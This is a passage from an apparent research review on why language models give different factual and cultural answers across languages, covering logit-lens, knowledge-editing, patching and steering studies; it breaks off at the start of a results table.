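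The measure favors the hypothesis because an earlier layer could be correct in any of dozens of languages, and the researchers took the best layer for each word, while the final answer had to be correct in one language at one layer. Lu and colleagues accepted only English at a single layer, so their 21.7% is not comparable with these percentages.

The word translation task is also more prone to late failures, because the word's meaning is already in the prompt and the model only has to interpret it. When the model couldn't do this, the share of late failures fell sharply. In Aya, which processed Telugu poorly, that share averaged 17.5% for Telugu words, compared with 71.6% for Spanish words. The output language also had some effect on whether the concept appeared at all. With Spanish words, it appeared in Aya up to 33 percentage points more often when the target language was English than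 when it was Amharic. Separating the task into solving and translating is therefore only an approximation.

Bafna and colleagues make a good case that a model can represent a concept but lack the word for it. For statement (c), this matters most for names and technical terms in languages the model writes badly. But a model that can't produce the Marathi word for "cat" hasn't replaced the concept with another. To show that final layers replace one fact with another, researchers would need to find that the model gives a wrong answer it can express in place of a right one it can't.

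### Newer and larger models

Bafna and colleagues repeated four of their language pairs with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The larger model found the concept about as often as the 8-billion-parameter model but produced the right word more often. Translation therefore accounted for a smaller share of its failures, though that share remained high. Scale seems to help particularly with the late translation step, but this evidence covers only four language pairs.

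In the closest follow-up from 2026, von Rad and colleagues examined OLMo-2-7B, an open model trained mainly on English and no larger than LLaMA2-7B. In a Spanish example, "London" ranked high in the late layers while "Londres" stayed low, and they saw the same pattern in a Chinese example. They then trained the model with rewards for correct answers in 12 languages, plus a bonus when all 12 were correct. After training, the form in the prompt language ranked above the English one. Two examples can't show how common the failure is. But accuracy on KLAR rose from 24.6% to 33.0% in seven of the training languages and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten languages not used in training.

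Another experiment by von Rad and colleagues suggests that a model can get worse at producing answers without losing the facts. Further training on translated talks barely changed OLMo's accuracy at choosing between four given answers, but lowered its KLAR score by 7.5 points in the seven languages and 5.0 points in the ten others. They attribute this to a disruption in how the model generates text. However, picking an answer from a list is easier than recalling it, so multiple-choice scores might not reveal a modest loss of knowledge.

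Larger models still give inconsistent answers across languages to questions based on KLAR. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* tested four models, including gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and compared the mix of answers that each gave in different languages over repeated runs. Its measure is zero when two languages produce the same mix. The average was 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for people's occupations, where several answers may be correct. The paper didn't look at individual layers, but one of its results bears on them. When Gemma 3 12B was asked in English to answer from the perspective of a German, Spanish or Bulgarian speaker, its answers usually moved towards those it gave in that language. So the model can produce part of the difference without converting to another language.

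A more direct test for commercial models is to ask a question in one language and request the answer in English, so the model doesn't have to convert the answer into the prompt language. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) did this in *NaijaFacts* with 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, asked in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Requesting answers in English barely changed average accuracy, which rose by 1.9 points in Yorùbá and 0.5 in Pidgin, and fell by 0.9 in Hausa and 0.2 in Igbo. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they don't know the facts rather than because they can't express them.

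Converting answers into Yorùbá seems to lose few correct facts on these questions, but the test gave conversion little chance to matter. Most of the answers are figures, and a fertility rate looks much the same in Yorùbá as in English. The models also knew few of the facts in any language, averaging 20% in English and 11% in Yorùbá. Answering in English could therefore have recovered only about nine points, and it recovered about two. On the same questions about Britain and the United States, accuracy fell by 22 to 24 points between English and Yorùbá, which left far more to recover, but Afolabi and colleagues ran the English-answer test only on the Nigerian facts.

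An early error, such as misreading a name in the question, could also persist when the output language changes, because the model would look up the wrong fact whichever language it answers in. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently when they fail to match the names of the people or places in it across languages.

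## What else makes factual answers differ between languages?

Lu and colleagues attributed 78.3% of Llama-3.2-3B's wrong answers to recall and 21.7% to the late step. These shares are rough, but they suggest that many errors have causes other than the late step. A model might store a fact separately for each language, so that learning it from Chinese text doesn't help the model answer in Spanish. It might store the fact once but fail to retrieve it when the question is in Spanish. Or it might retrieve the fact with so little confidence that its answer changes from run to run.

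### Do models store a fact once or once per language?

A model may give the same answer in two languages because both draw on one record of the fact, or because it learned the fact separately in each. To distinguish these cases, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, changed facts in one language and asked about them in another. A false birthplace for Alan Turing inserted through English should also turn up in French if the two languages share a record, but the French answer should stay the same if they don't.

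They inserted the false facts with knowledge editing, which changes a few of a model's weights. One method, ROME, treats a perceptron in the middle layers as a lookup table. The key is the internal state for a name, such as "Bach", and the value is what the perceptron adds to the residual stream. ROME adjusts the weights so that the same key produces a new value, for instance one that leads the model to name a different city. A related method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. Most of the reported results come from MEMIT, but they correlated strongly (0.87) with those from other methods.

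The facts came from CLIKE, a new collection of about 35,000 facts in 13 languages. For each language, Ifergan and colleagues took 500 facts that the model could recall and edited the model to replace each answer with a false but plausible one. They counted how many successful edits also changed the answer in each of the other languages.

BLOOM-7B shared the most between languages with different scripts. On average, it recalled 36% of the facts it knew in one language when asked in a language with another script, but only 8.4% of the edits carried over. Mistral-7B had the highest figures between languages with the same script, 54.7% and 37.6%. If a model stored each fact it knew in two languages only once, the two figures should be about equal. By this rough comparison, Mistral stores a single copy of about two-thirds of the facts it knows in two languages with the same script, and BLOOM does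 so for about a quarter of those it knows in two languages with different scripts.

The effect of script may be partly an artefact of editing. "Leipzig" has the same spelling in English and French, so an edit could carry over by raising the scores of the same tokens. In Russian, the Cyrillic spelling of "Bach" may produce a different key, in which case the edit has no effect even if the model stores the fact only once. And if the new value mainly favours the English tokens for a city, the final layers may have no concept to convert into Russian. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence of separate storage. Ifergan and colleagues also warn that methods aimed at the middle layers can miss interactions elsewhere.

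Script isn't the only influence, either. Hindi and Bengali have different scripts, though the paper treats them as having a common one. The fairly high sharing it reports between them in BLOOM and Mistral must therefore have another source, perhaps the close relationship between the languages. In BLOOM, 28% of edits carried over from Italian to Hindi, which also have different scripts.

Better sharing of facts between languages could make the models much more accurate, whatever the cause of the differences. On average, the models could recall 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. According to the paper's abstract, full sharing could raise accuracy in the best language by up to 150%, but these averages imply a gain of about 54%.

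Research since then suggests that models mostly share stored facts across languages, with many exceptions. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, also from 2024, had already distinguished independent, shared and transferred knowledge in multilingual BERT. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) review later work in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* and conclude that models mostly encode knowledge independently of language, but less so for uncommon facts.

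How often a fact appears in the training text could explain these exceptions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed the open model OLMo-7B through its training. Within each language, the model was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often. In Russian, it recalled nearly all facts that occurred more than a thousand times. A model can learn such common facts from Russian text alone, so shared storage matters most for rare ones.

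Rare facts do sometimes transfer between languages. Piratla and colleagues describe a question from a Hindi source about which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh. They found the place name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet the model answered correctly in almost every language. This is hard to explain if the model stores facts strictly separately for each language.

### Which steps of recall depend on language?

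Even a fact that a model stores only once may be harder to retrieve from some languages. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) traced recall in several multilingual models, including XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion). It started from an account of English models in which the model first adds related information to the state for the name in the question, so the state for "France" comes to contain facts about the country. Information about the relation, such as "capital of", moves to the last token, and the model then extracts the matching fact.

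To find out when the prompt's language affects the answer, Fierro and colleagues saved the model's state at the last token of an English prompt and pasted it into a prompt in another language. For example, they could paste the state for "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about France's official language. When they did this in the middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM often answered the English prompt's question in the other prompt's language, which in this example would be "París". This suggests that the state already contained the relation the English prompt asked about, but not the output language.

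In another experiment, both prompts asked for the same relation but about different countries. When Fierro and colleagues pasted the state from an English prompt about France's capital into a Spanish prompt about Germany's capital, the model typically answered "Berlin", the city's English name. The state now contained the output language, but the answer still came from the country in the Spanish prompt. So an instruction formed in English can extract a fact from a Spanish name, which suggests that the model represents both the name and the relation largely independently of language. The extraction itself depends on language, because the output language reaches the last token just before the fact is extracted.

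If Fierro and colleagues are right about their models, those models select the answer when the output language is already in place, rather than first finding it in English and then translating it. Recall and conversion therefore overlap. A Chinese question could then produce "Toronto" because the extraction went wrong, without the model first finding "Ottawa" and then losing it during conversion. Wang and colleagues inferred a different order for LLaMA2 and BLOOM, in which the answer comes before the language.

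Both results may be right, since Fierro and colleagues didn't test Llama models, which have less multilingual training data than XGLM and EuroLLM. The methods also detect different things. A signal for the output language could be present, and strong enough to affect the output when patched, well before the states for two languages look different overall.

Fierro and colleagues also found that the late perceptrons extract the answer in most languages, whereas attention does most of the extraction in English. The final layers therefore help recall facts, but in a somewhat different way outside English. However, the study only covered facts that the models recalled correctly, so failures might have another cause. EuroLLM got 2,332 facts right in English but only 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese, too few for the researchers to include Japanese.

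Two results suggest that models often form a weaker signal of what a question asks for when the question isn't in English. In some languages, replacing the model's internal state for the relation with the one from English made the right answer more probable. Lu and colleagues used the logit lens to look for English words that name the relation, such as "religion". At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, such a word was the top token for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of non-English prompts. This search could have missed relations that the model represented in another form. But with five worked examples in the prompt, the non-English rate moved closer to the English rate, and recall improved as well.

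### Failures that need no translation

When the answer to a multiple-choice question is just a letter, the final layers don't have to convert a concept into a word in another language. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B with such questions. On a reading test, the model got 80.3% right in English, 72.0% in French and 55.4% in Hindi. Converting concepts into French or Hindi words can't explain that gap.

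One study tested whether the model's internal states were less similar to the English ones for the questions it got wrong. It compared questions that the model got right in both languages with those it got right only in English. One of its measures counts a question as aligned if its state with each answer option is closer to the English version with the same option than to the English version with a different option. Alignment was higher for the questions the model got right in both languages in 30 of 33 comparisons, but only 8 of the differences were statistically significant. The comparisons are also not independent, because they used three overlapping measures on the same 11 sets of questions.

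Ravisankar and colleagues got clearer evidence from patching. They took 148 questions from the reading test that Llama got right in English and wrong in Italian, and copied the model's state from the English run into the Italian run. As a control, they used the state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. At the second-to-last token in layer 14 of 32, the state from the same question corrected 68.9% of the answers. For 41.2% of the questions, that state corrected the answer and the control did not, so its effect went beyond favouring a particular letter.

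At the same token, patches after about layer 25 had little effect, which suggests that the model had already passed its decision to the last token. Together with the letter answers, this suggests that many of these errors probably arise before the final layers. The patches don't show exactly where, because a state from a successful English run may already contain the result of steps that failed later in the Italian run. The tests measure reading and common sense, so they provide little evidence about facts the model has to recall from memory.

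Bandarkar and colleagues studied factual recall in two larger models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small perceptrons, called experts, instead of one large one. For each token, a router sends the state to 8 of the layer's 128 experts. The researchers asked each factual question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router used more when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

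They then switched off the experts they had found for each question, about 20 on average in GLM and 17 in Qwen, out of roughly 6,000. This was the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| The same number chosen at random | 5.0 | 4.4 |

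A small set of experts is often needed for a particular fact, and the models use these experts less in languages where they get the fact wrong. The search left out the first and last few layers, so this difference already exists before the final layers. The search can't show whether the final layers matter less, because it excluded them on the assumption that they mainly format the output. The researchers also averaged the routing over the question and the answer, so writing the wrong answer may cause some of the difference.

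Bandarkar and colleagues also tried to increase the routers' use of these experts in all languages, but saw no improvement. They suggest that the experts were missing information from earlier steps. That would fit a recall failure that begins before the model reaches the stored fact.

### Do answers simply vary more in some languages?

Rephrasing a question in the same language can also change the answer. Bandarkar and colleagues also asked 250 questions in 11 English phrasings each. GLM answered 76 of the questions correctly in some phrasings and incorrectly in others, and Qwen did so on 125. Rerunning the same prompt or changing it slightly changed only 1–2% of the results at the low temperature they used. Some facts seem to be so weakly established in the models that a new phrasing, in English or any other language, can make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

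Piratla and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that this kind of instability causes most of the gap between languages. Their main example is a question from a Hindi source about when Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gives the right answer, 1992, in Hindi. If the model didn't recognise the name in Hebrew, its guesses could fall anywhere in history. If it recognised the name but was less sure of the date, its answers should spread around 1992. In the languages they plotted, the answers did spread around 1992.

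They call an error biased if the model's most likely answer changes with the language, and unbiased if the most likely answer stays the same but becomes less certain. In their model, the scores for the possible answers are a pattern $z$ multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$P_{\text{source}}=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_s z),\qquad
P_{\text{target}}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_t z) & \text{unbiased}\\ \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_t z_b) & \text{biased}\end{cases}$$

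Here $z_b$ is a pattern with a different top answer. The quantity to estimate, $\pi$, is the share of unbiased questions.

In an invented example, the Hindi scores are 3 for 1992, 1 for 1986 and 0 for 2001. The Hebrew scores are half as large in both the unbiased and biased cases, but in the biased case the scores for 1992 and 1986 are swapped.

| Language and case | 1992 (%) | 1986 (%) | 2001 (%) | Agreement with a single Hindi answer (%) |
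|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.4 | 11.4 | 4.2 | – |
| Hebrew, unbiased | 62.9 | 23.1 | 14.0 | 56 |
| Hebrew, biased | 23.1 | 62.9 | 14.0 | 27 |

Asking a question once in each language produces plenty of disagreement in both the unbiased and the biased case. If researchers ask many times and take the most common answer in each language, the languages almost always agree in the unbiased case and almost never in the biased one. Setting the temperature to zero is not a good substitute for asking many times. On the Kreeda Bharti question, Gemini gave 1986 every time at temperature zero, while its answers averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature.

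Piratla and colleagues therefore collected ten responses per question and language from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For ECLeKTic, they converted each response into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the vectors. A question counted as unbiased if the averages for the source and target languages were about as close as the averages for correct answers in different languages. The resulting $\pi$ was about 0.9, compared with about 0.95 on multiple-choice questions with answer options in a mixture of languages.

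The paper's formula also predicts that a confident answer in the source language should carry over to other languages. Suppose there are ten possible answers, the language model gives one of them 99% of the time in Hindi, and its scores for the answers are half as large in Hebrew. The formula implies that it gives the same answer at least 77% of the time in Hebrew. In the experiments, agreement between languages rose with confidence in the source language. But facts that appear often in the training text would show the same pattern if a language model had learned them separately in several languages.

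### How much does variance explain?

The estimate of 90 to 95% is a share of questions, including those the model gets right in both languages, not a share of errors. GPT-5 was right in only one of the two languages for 21.4% of the pairs in ECLeKTic. If 10% of questions are biased and all of them fall in this group, they could account for almost half of the disagreement. Piratla and colleagues found translation mistakes when they checked a few of the biased cases, so the true share may be smaller.

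Averages can also hide a bias. For ECLeKTic, the researchers combined the responses from all 11 target languages before comparing them with the source language. If a model tended to answer 1982 in Hebrew and 2002 in Japanese, the average would be 1992 even though the answers in both languages were biased. This measure can therefore easily miss an error specific to one language, which statement (c) predicts.

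The questions about years do not involve the vectors. Accuracy in the target languages rose with more responses per question, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models shown. This is good evidence that variance causes a large part of the gap on these questions, but there are few of them, so a real difference could remain undetected.

In another experiment, the prompt contained the same question in several languages. With five extra translations, the share of pairs that GPT-5 got right in both languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's share rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. Piratla and colleagues take this as further support for their account. But the translations also give the model more chances to recognise a name, so a failure of recall would explain the gain just as well.

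Even if variance explains most of the gap, it doesn't show which part of the model is responsible. In the invented example, the Hebrew scores follow the same pattern as the Hindi scores at half the strength. Weak recall in the middle layers could cause this. The final layers could also cause it if a strong push towards the output language shrinks the differences between the answers' scores. Piratla and colleagues studied only the models' responses and say the underlying cause is still unclear.

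Some evidence suggests a cause before the final layers. When Ravisankar and colleagues corrected answers by pasting in matching English states, the model was more confident in those answers than in ones corrected with unrelated states. So the state in the middle layers can affect the model's confidence as well as its choice, at least on a reading test in an 8-billion-parameter model.

In the Ottawa case, the Chinese "Toronto" ranked above the Chinese "Ottawa", which Piratla and colleagues would call a biased error. LLaMA2-7B is older and much smaller than the models they tested, so biased errors may have become less common as models improved. Nobody has run both kinds of test on the same model and questions.

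Such a study could separate the explanations, because they predict different combinations of results. Response variance has two rows in the table because it could come from weak recall or from a late step that flattens the scores. Repeated sampling can't distinguish between these two causes, but the logit lens might.

| Explanation for a wrong answer | Logit lens | Repeated sampling | Editing the fact in another language |
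|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | The right answer never leads | Taking the most common answer doesn't help | The edit doesn't carry over |
| Failed recall from a shared store | The right answer never leads | Taking the most common answer doesn't help | The edit carries over only if the model can reach the fact from the prompt language |
| Weak recall | The right answer leads narrowly from the middle layers on | Answers vary, but the right one is the most common | The edit carries over, but the new answer appears less reliably |
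| Late step that favours a wrong answer | The right answer leads, then falls behind near the end | The same wrong answer is the most common | The edit carries over unless the late step also works against the new answer |
| Late step that flattens the scores | The right answer leads clearly, then its lead shrinks near the end | Answers vary, but the right one is the most common | The edit carries over, but the new answer appears less reliably |

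## Does asking in a language bring out the culture of its speakers?

Someone who asks in Turkish what people usually drink with dinner probably wants an answer about Turkey, so users would expect the answer to differ between languages. But when asked in Japanese what color pumpkins are, GPT-4o said orange, and it changed its answer to green only when the question mentioned Japan. A model that can give the local answer may not do so when the language is the only clue.

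Veselovsky and colleagues call this the explicit–implicit localisation gap. An explicit prompt names the country, while an implicit one only uses its language. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two:

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(c\circ q)=y\}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(q_{\text{tr}})=y_{\text{tr}}\}\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question in English, $c$ is a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and $q_{\text{tr}}$ is the question in Turkish without that sentence. The model's answer is $\hat y$, and $y$ and $y_{\text{tr}}$ are the local answer in English and in Turkish. The function $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, so each average is an accuracy. If a model picks the local answer for 90% of the explicit prompts and 60% of the implicit ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. In their 2025 preprint, Veselovsky and colleagues defined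 the gap with the model's probabilities, but the version published in 2026 uses accuracy.

### Naming the country or using its language

The benchmark has 11,974 questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each offers two options, one of them American. Some ask for the user's most likely name (Sergey or Bill, for example) or city. Others ask about customs, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

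These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Bengali, Bangladesh | French, France | Russian, Russia | Turkish, Turkey | English, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 68 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 57 | 53 | 23 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
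| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

Most gaps are above 10 points, and larger models tend to have smaller ones. The least certain figure is the 68-point gap for Aya in Bengali. Elsewhere, the paper reports that Aya's accuracy averages 76.3% with explicit prompts and 69.7% with implicit ones, a gap of under 7 points, but the gaps in the table average about 30. Aya also gave no valid answer to 11 to 18% of the questions without context, depending on the question type.

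Outside the English column, the two prompts differ in language as well as context, so a model that reads Bengali badly would show a gap even if it always tried to answer for Bangladesh. Taken literally, the formula also counts a refusal as a failure, though refusing to guess a stranger's name seems sensible. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names.

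In a follow-up test, the researchers told the model which language the user was speaking instead of naming a country. GPT-4o then chose the local answer in 88.5% of cases, compared with 77.6% for implicit prompts and 89.2% for explicit ones. Llama 3.1 70B and both Gemma models also closed most or all of the gap between implicit and explicit prompts. These models evidently associate Turkish with Turkey, but a question written in Turkish activates that association less than a sentence saying that the user speaks Turkish. Naming the language helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct much less, raising its accuracy from 55.5% to 64.5%, compared with 89.8% when the prompt named the country.

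Putting even a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question shrank most gaps considerably. Part of this effect may be trivial, because one of the four Turkish words, "Istanbul", was also a possible answer to the questions about cities.

### Is the default American?

Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that models often default to English-centred answers. But naming the United States in an English prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 34 points, more than naming any other country did. The gain should have been small if the model already defaulted to American answers.

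Other results for Gemma 2 9B are also evidence against a strong American default on this benchmark. In one version of the test, each question had five options, one per culture, so random guessing would pick the American one 20% of the time. With English prompts that named no country, Gemma picked it 21.9% of the time. When asked in English for "a recipe for a local dish", one of its answers was ribollita, a Tuscan soup. Gemma seems not to default to any one country in English, which is reasonable because people use English all over the world.

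Other tests do find an American default. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a survey about cultural values. Most of the models leaned towards the United States when the prompt named no culture. In one case from *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 had to say how many eggs were in a basket, using words such as "some" or "half". American cues in the conversation never changed the answer, as if the model already treated the user as American. A Brazilian name and a mention of samba changed the answer to "half", but "I am from Brazil" changed it back to "some".

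The default probably depends on the question. A model may strongly favour one colour for pumpkins, learned mostly from English text, but have no default for the user's name.

### Does the local language help at all?

*Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which prompts in a culture's main language seemed to bring out more relevant knowledge of that culture. The prompt language can also affect answers to questions that aren't about culture. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a language model judged which of six cultures an answer most likely reflected, based on values, tone and style. For general requests for advice, the culture it chose changed with the language of the request.

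Some newer studies find almost no average benefit from asking in the local language. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models averaged 47.48% on cultural sensitivity when prompted in the local language and 47.54% when prompted in English, but the effect varied by country. Local-language prompts scored 0.9 to 6.3 points higher than English ones for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points lower for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. The paper's tentative explanation is that much detailed writing about non-European societies, such as travel writing, is in English. With seven countries and such small differences, the pattern could have other causes.

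A model may do poorly in the local language because it lacks cultural knowledge or because it has trouble with the language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates these causes by adding questions unrelated to culture. In an invented example, a model's accuracy on general questions falls from 80% in English to 60% in Swahili, while its accuracy on questions about East African customs falls from 55% to 50%. The drop is 15 points smaller on the cultural questions, so Swahili seems to improve the model's access to cultural knowledge by about that much.

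Percentages are hard to compare when the two sets of questions differ in difficulty. The study therefore uses a Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the model's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

One study estimates models' ability separately for each language and type of question, then compares the estimates. It concludes that models do worse in local languages largely because of limited proficiency in those languages rather than missing cultural knowledge.

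*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that a lack of cultural knowledge can be the larger problem. Switching from English to Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria, made no significant difference to the accuracy or richness of cultural content in six of eight models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS 120B. Linguistic quality fell significantly in five models. The study attributes the poor content to gaps that already existed in English. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that nothing changed, but it offers little support for the idea that asking in Igbo brings out knowledge the models don't show in English.

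### The cost of naming the country

If language is a weak cue, users could say where they live instead. Veselovsky and colleagues tested how naming a country affects longer texts. They used 24 prompts, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. They then measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Naming a country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B. The smaller rise for GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, could be chance.

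GPT-4o, which judged the answers, also rated them as more stereotypical when the prompt named a culture. Gemma 2 9B's English texts had a stereotype score of 0.40 when the prompt mentioned the United States and 0.01 when it didn't. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a story about a boy and a kite that mentions no culture can hardly contain a cultural cliché. In all five languages, GPT-4o also found the answers more faithful to the culture when the prompt named it. Users who name their country therefore get more local content, but the model may rely on a few familiar images.

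### At which layers does the cultural cue work?

Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, to find where the cue affects the answer. In their example, an English prompt asks for a common name and offers "1. George" and "2. Sergey", and the model answers 1. A Russian translation of the prompt labels the same options A and B. The researchers copied the internal state at the last token of the Russian prompt into the English run, one layer at a time.

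If the model still answers 1, the patch has not changed its choice. If it answers B, the copied state already contains the finished answer to the Russian prompt. If it answers 2, the patch has changed the choice to Sergey, but the model still uses the English prompt's labels. The answer 2 became much more likely around layer 23 and faded by layer 30, after which the model answered B. Patches from prompts that named the country had a stronger effect at the same layers.

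The model therefore seems to choose between the cultures somewhat past the middle of the network, well before its last layers. But the copied state may have encoded "the second option" rather than "the Russian one". In the example, Sergey comes second in both prompts, so either would produce the answer 2. Shuffling the options in one prompt would show which one the state encoded.

Steering gives better evidence for a cultural signal. The researchers took prompts that named a country, where Gemma chose the local answer, and the same prompts without the country, where it didn't. They built a steering vector from the average states for the two groups and added it, multiplied by up to 2, at every token the model generated. The vector increased the number of local answers when added between about layers 19 and 28.

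A vector built only from questions about names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 46.6% to 89.6%. A vector that encoded only "the second option" or "Sergey" could not have done this. Vectors built from English prompts also worked on prompts in other languages, so what they encode doesn't depend much on the prompt language.

The researchers also averaged the vectors of all cultures except the one they were testing. With two options, one of them always American, such a vector might only mean "not American". For the American questions, it did work best when they subtracted it. The version with five options is a fairer test:

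| Prompt | Language only (%) | Average of the other cultures' vectors (%) | The culture's own vector (%) | Country named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 41.8 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| French | 23.3 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
| Russian | 28.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkish | 28.5 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| English | 21.9 | 37.1 | 59.6 | 84.8 |

The averaged vector used for Turkish prompts is built without Turkish examples, yet it raises the share of Turkish answers by about 16 points. The model must therefore get the information about which culture to choose from the prompt, and the vector seems to make it rely more on this information, which it otherwise underuses. The effect is small in French. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for each culture and don't mention using separate questions to make that choice.

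A vector for one culture is also imprecise. When Gemma was asked in English for a traditional dance, it described the dabke, a dance from the Levant, with the Turkish vector, and bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India, with the Bangladeshi one. The steered texts were more varied than the explicit ones, and GPT-4o judged them less stereotypical in every language but French. But steering lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Even the American vector lowered the TruthfulQA score by almost 8 points, so part of the loss may come simply from disturbing the network.

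The answers in the patching experiment were only digits or letters, as in Ravisankar and colleagues' reading test. The model could still fail to choose the local answer, so weak localisation doesn't require a failure in conversion. But the experiment doesn't show what the final layers add when the model writes out a name, a recipe or a story.

### Facts with several right answers

The chess champion Boris Spassky was a citizen of the Soviet Union and later of France. A model that names one country in English and the other in German is correct both times, but it gives the two users different impressions of him. Alexander Manev studied facts like this in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*. His dataset covers seven relations, including citizenship, religion, occupation and capitals, in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. He took the questions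 from KLAR, a collection built by Wang and colleagues, and rechecked every answer after finding factual and translation errors.

Since several answers can be right, Manev compared how often a model gave each one. He put each question to four models ten times per language, at each of two temperatures. GPT-5.1 converted the answers into standard English forms. He then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the mix of answers in one language, $P$, and the mix in another, $Q$. With logarithms to base 2, which his values imply, the formula is:

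$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\frac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The sums run over all answers $a$, and $M$ is the average of the two mixes. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they share no answers. For example, suppose a model answers "Soviet Union" eight times and "France" twice in English, and the reverse in German. The average mix is half and half, and the distance is 0.53.

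Averaged over models and language pairs, the distance was 0.125 for capitals, 0.363 for religions, 0.397 for cities of origin and 0.405 for occupations.

However, some of this distance would appear even if language had no effect. If a model has no preference between two answers in either language, its ten responses could easily split 6 to 4 in English and 4 to 6 in German, which gives a distance of 0.17. Averaged over all possible splits, the distance would be about 0.15, more than Manev found for capitals. With four equally likely answers, it would be above 0.3. Most questions about capitals have one dominant answer and would produce much less noise, but questions about occupations may not have one.

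Manev doesn't report a same-language control for this noise. He argues that the differences are systematic because they appeared at both temperatures, but noise from small samples would also appear at both. Comparing language pairs is more helpful. The average distance was 0.126 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.282 between Bulgarian and Korean. If chance had the same effect in every language, it could account for at most 0.126 of the Bulgarian-Korean distance. The rest could reflect different preferences in Bulgarian and Korean, or answers that vary more from run to run in those languages, as Piratla and colleagues would expect.

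### Can English prompts produce the German answers?

Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions with the mix of answers it gave in Bulgarian, German or Spanish. He tried three methods:

- A persona prompt told the model to take the perspective of a typical person who was born, grew up and lives in the country.
- A steering vector pushed the model from the answers it preferred in English towards those it preferred in the other language.
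- Preference tuning trained a small set of additional weights to make the second kind of answer more likely than the first.

He also wrote 50 everyday scenarios in English for each language, using drafts from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. One is about getting rid of empty plastic bottles. The English-centred answer is the recycling bin at home, and the German one is the supermarket machine that refunds the deposit.

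The first three columns of numbers show the distance to the target language's answers, so lower is better. They come from the set of contrasting answers that gave Manev the most reliable results. The last column shows how often the model, run at temperature zero, chose the local option in the scenarios.

| Method | Bulgarian | German | Spanish | Local option in scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
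| None | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.466 | 32.7 |
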